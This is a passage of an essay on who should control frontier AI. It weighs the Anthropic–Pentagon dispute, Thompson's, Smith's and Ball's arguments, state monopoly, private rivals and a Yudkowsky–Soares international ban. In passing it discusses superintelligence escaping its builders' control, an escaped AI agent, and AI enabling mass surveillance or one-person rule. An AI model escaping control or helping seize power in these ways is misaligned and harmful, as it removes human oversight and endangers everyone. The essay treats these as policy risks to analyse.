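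### "The people with guns"

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thought that arguments about contracts missed the point. He begins Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* by calling international law fake because nobody can enforce it against a powerful state. Gruber (2026) quotes the passage in which Thompson applies this to AI, using Amodei's comparison of advanced AI to nuclear weapons. If a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, Thompson argues, the government would have had every incentive to destroy the company. He concedes that current models are nowhere near strong enough to rival the military. But if they are heading that way, he thinks either Anthropic leaves the final decisions to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

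Noah Smith agrees in Noahpinion, although he dislikes Hegseth's style and is a friend of Thompson's target, Amodei. He argues that a state can no longer make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it. The owner of one nuclear bomb could destroy a city and nobody could stop him, even though the bomb would not beat the whole American military. Smith thinks a company with sole control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have much more power than the bomb's owner. If that company were Anthropic, Amodei would in effect be "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies each had a superintelligence, their chiefs would rule as warlords. Smith says Anthropic must either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and he recommends that it submit.

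Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration, takes the other side in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*. He grants the administration's point that military contracts often limit how the military may use a product, but the limits are usually technical. A maker may say that a jet is not certified above a certain altitude, whereas Anthropic was closer to telling the air force not to fly there. Ball thinks private firms probably should not set such policies and the military should not accept them. But two administrations had accepted Anthropic's terms, and he thinks the sensible response was to cancel the contract and write a rule against similar terms in future ones.

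Ball objects to punishing the company for saying no. He imagines the military asking Google to sell it everyone's search histories and threatening to label Google a supply chain risk if it refuses. The government would pay, but Google could neither set terms nor decline the sale, and Ball thinks private property would then mean very little. He also warns against equating democratic control with government control. A reader of Smith's essay made a related practical point, that a future Democratic administration could use the same power against SpaceX or Palantir.

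Thompson and Ball agree on more than it seems. In an interview on TBPN, a technology talk show, Thompson said that he shares Anthropic's worry about surveillance and wants Congress to pass a new law, because the old ones were written on the assumption that someone had to go and tap a phone line, and computers have removed that obstacle. Ball also thinks that passing a law is the proper way to change policy, though he says hardly anyone in Washington still expects it to work. They disagree about what a company may do in the meantime. Thompson thinks that if the law is not the standard, an unelected executive ends up deciding. Ball would reply that the executive is deciding only what to sell.

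### A prediction or a justification?

Readers disagreed about what Thompson had argued. Gruber took his column as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel called it a case for fascism. Thompson told TBPN that the column was "not a normative article". When he called a private power of this kind intolerable, he meant intolerable to people with power, not to himself. He thinks people with guns will want a say in anything important enough, whether or not they are entitled to one.

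Smith says that nobody can reasonably expect a state to allow a private superweapon, and then that Anthropic ought to submit. The first claim is a prediction and the second is advice, and he gives no reason why the state deserves to win. His argument applies to any state, "a republic, a democracy, or otherwise", and he mentions the Chinese Communist Party among the governments that the warlords would displace. If a state's need to survive justified seizing AI, it would justify the Chinese government as much as the American one, and it would also have justified King George III in disarming the American colonists.

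Nozick's theory also counts against the argument. Under the further-decision principle, the strongest protection firm may not suppress a rival merely for growing strong. A government that destroyed Anthropic for building what Thompson calls a power base would be doing almost the same thing. Declining to sell the army a product is even less like an attack than raising one's own army.

A better justification would rest on citizens' rights instead of the state's survival. If a company were about to use a superintelligence to rule people without their consent, those people would have the right to defend themselves, and a minimal state could defend them on their behalf. But the same reasoning permits citizens to resist a government that is about to use AI to rule them without their consent, so it gives the state no special right.

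Events so far only partly match what Thompson's argument predicts. Hegseth's threats fit it well, but by late November the government had neither destroyed Anthropic nor made it accept the disputed term, and the two sides were in court. The administration was also divided. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Thompson can fairly answer that the real test will come when AI is much stronger, but that means nobody has yet seen what he predicted.

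### Control by the state

If governments took charge of the most powerful AI, this would do more to prevent misuse by criminals than misuse by officials. A government could guard the weights as it guards warheads, and a private person who wanted to do harm could not open an account.

The effect of a state monopoly on accidents is less clear. A single operator with no customers to please could be careful, but a government racing a foreign rival might not be, and secrecy would hide its mistakes. The dispute over autonomous weapons is a small example. Ball reports that Anthropic judged today's models too unreliable to make life-and-death decisions, but did not oppose such weapons outright. Thompson assumes that the models are not good enough, but thinks the military should be the one to judge. If he is right about both, terms allowing "all lawful uses" would let the military make a mistake that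 Anthropic had foreseen.

The worst danger of this remedy is tyranny. A government that wants to watch everyone needs thousands of officials willing to read people's messages, but a single AI that never refuses could replace them. According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), Ball fears that state ownership would eventually lead to tyranny. He would rather have regulators supervise AI companies as they supervise banks, and give the government priority access to computing power in an emergency.

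A government might not be able to take full ownership of frontier AI. Thompson points out that the American government built the first nuclear weapons itself, whereas private companies pay for AI by selling it to everyone. He puts typical government contracts at a few billion dollars and the industry's spending on data centres and equipment at hundreds of billions a year. So state control would more likely mean giving orders to companies than replacing them.

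### Many private holders

Leaving frontier AI in many private hands can be a weak safeguard against tyranny. A government must then persuade someone to help it, but it needs only one company to agree. When Anthropic refused, the Department of War turned to OpenAI, though Thompson understood that OpenAI had kept the freedom to stop its models from doing domestic surveillance. If five companies could do a job, and each independently had an even chance of refusing it on principle, the chance that all five would refuse would be 1 in 32.

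Several rivals can check a would-be private emperor better than one can, though Smith would say that this only replaces an emperor with warlords. A possible reply, based on Lemennicier's argument, is that the rivals would deter one another. But deterrence requires each rival to know who attacked it and to be able to hit back. Neither is certain with computer attacks, and an AI agent that has escaped its owner may have nothing it fears losing.

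Accidents and misuse become more likely as more parties hold a dangerous technology, just as 190 nuclear states would have more accidents than nine. Variety among models offers some protection, since a flaw in one company's model may not be in another's. That helps if the harm from each failure is limited, but not if a single failure can kill everyone.

### A ban that binds states too

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares believe that a single failure could kill everyone. They want an international ban on building superintelligence, with no exception for governments. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that states would comply out of self-interest. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its builders want, they say, so a state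 that built one would be destroyed along with its rivals. They note that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies.

This reasoning depends heavily on what leaders believe. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might build a superintelligence if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse, but many experts disagree, and some governments may too. If ten countries could build a superintelligence and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of finding the gamble attractive, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

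They therefore want monitoring, and military force against a state that persists after clear warnings. Thompson, who disagrees with much of the AI safety movement, credits Yudkowsky with honesty about where this leads. The proposal's precedent is the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. But the United States bombed Iran to keep it from getting nuclear weapons while holding thousands of warheads itself, so it was enforcing a rule that it doesn't follow. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it binds every member alike. The United States finished destroying its own declared stockpile of chemical weapons in 2023.

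A ban is the only one of the three remedies that treats the state and Bobby alike. If it held, it would also do the most to prevent an accident with a superintelligence, and it would keep any emperor or president from using one to rule. It would do much less to prevent misuse of existing models. It would also require inspectors with access to every large computing centre, and a coalition strong enough to punish a defector. Officials could abuse both the access and the power to punish, though an inspector has less to gain by cheating if their own government is also barred from building a superintelligence.

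Libertarians would disagree about enforcing such a treaty. Rothbard's call for joint disarmament is the closest thing to it in his work, but he condemned all wars between states, even in a good cause, because they kill innocent people and taxpayers have to fund them. Nozick's principle is more permissive. If a superintelligence would escape control without anyone deciding that it should, a half-built one resembles country Y's device with its countdown running, and others may stop it once the danger is great enough. They would still have to prove that it was on course to escape without any further decision, and to stop it without harming the people who live next to the data centre.
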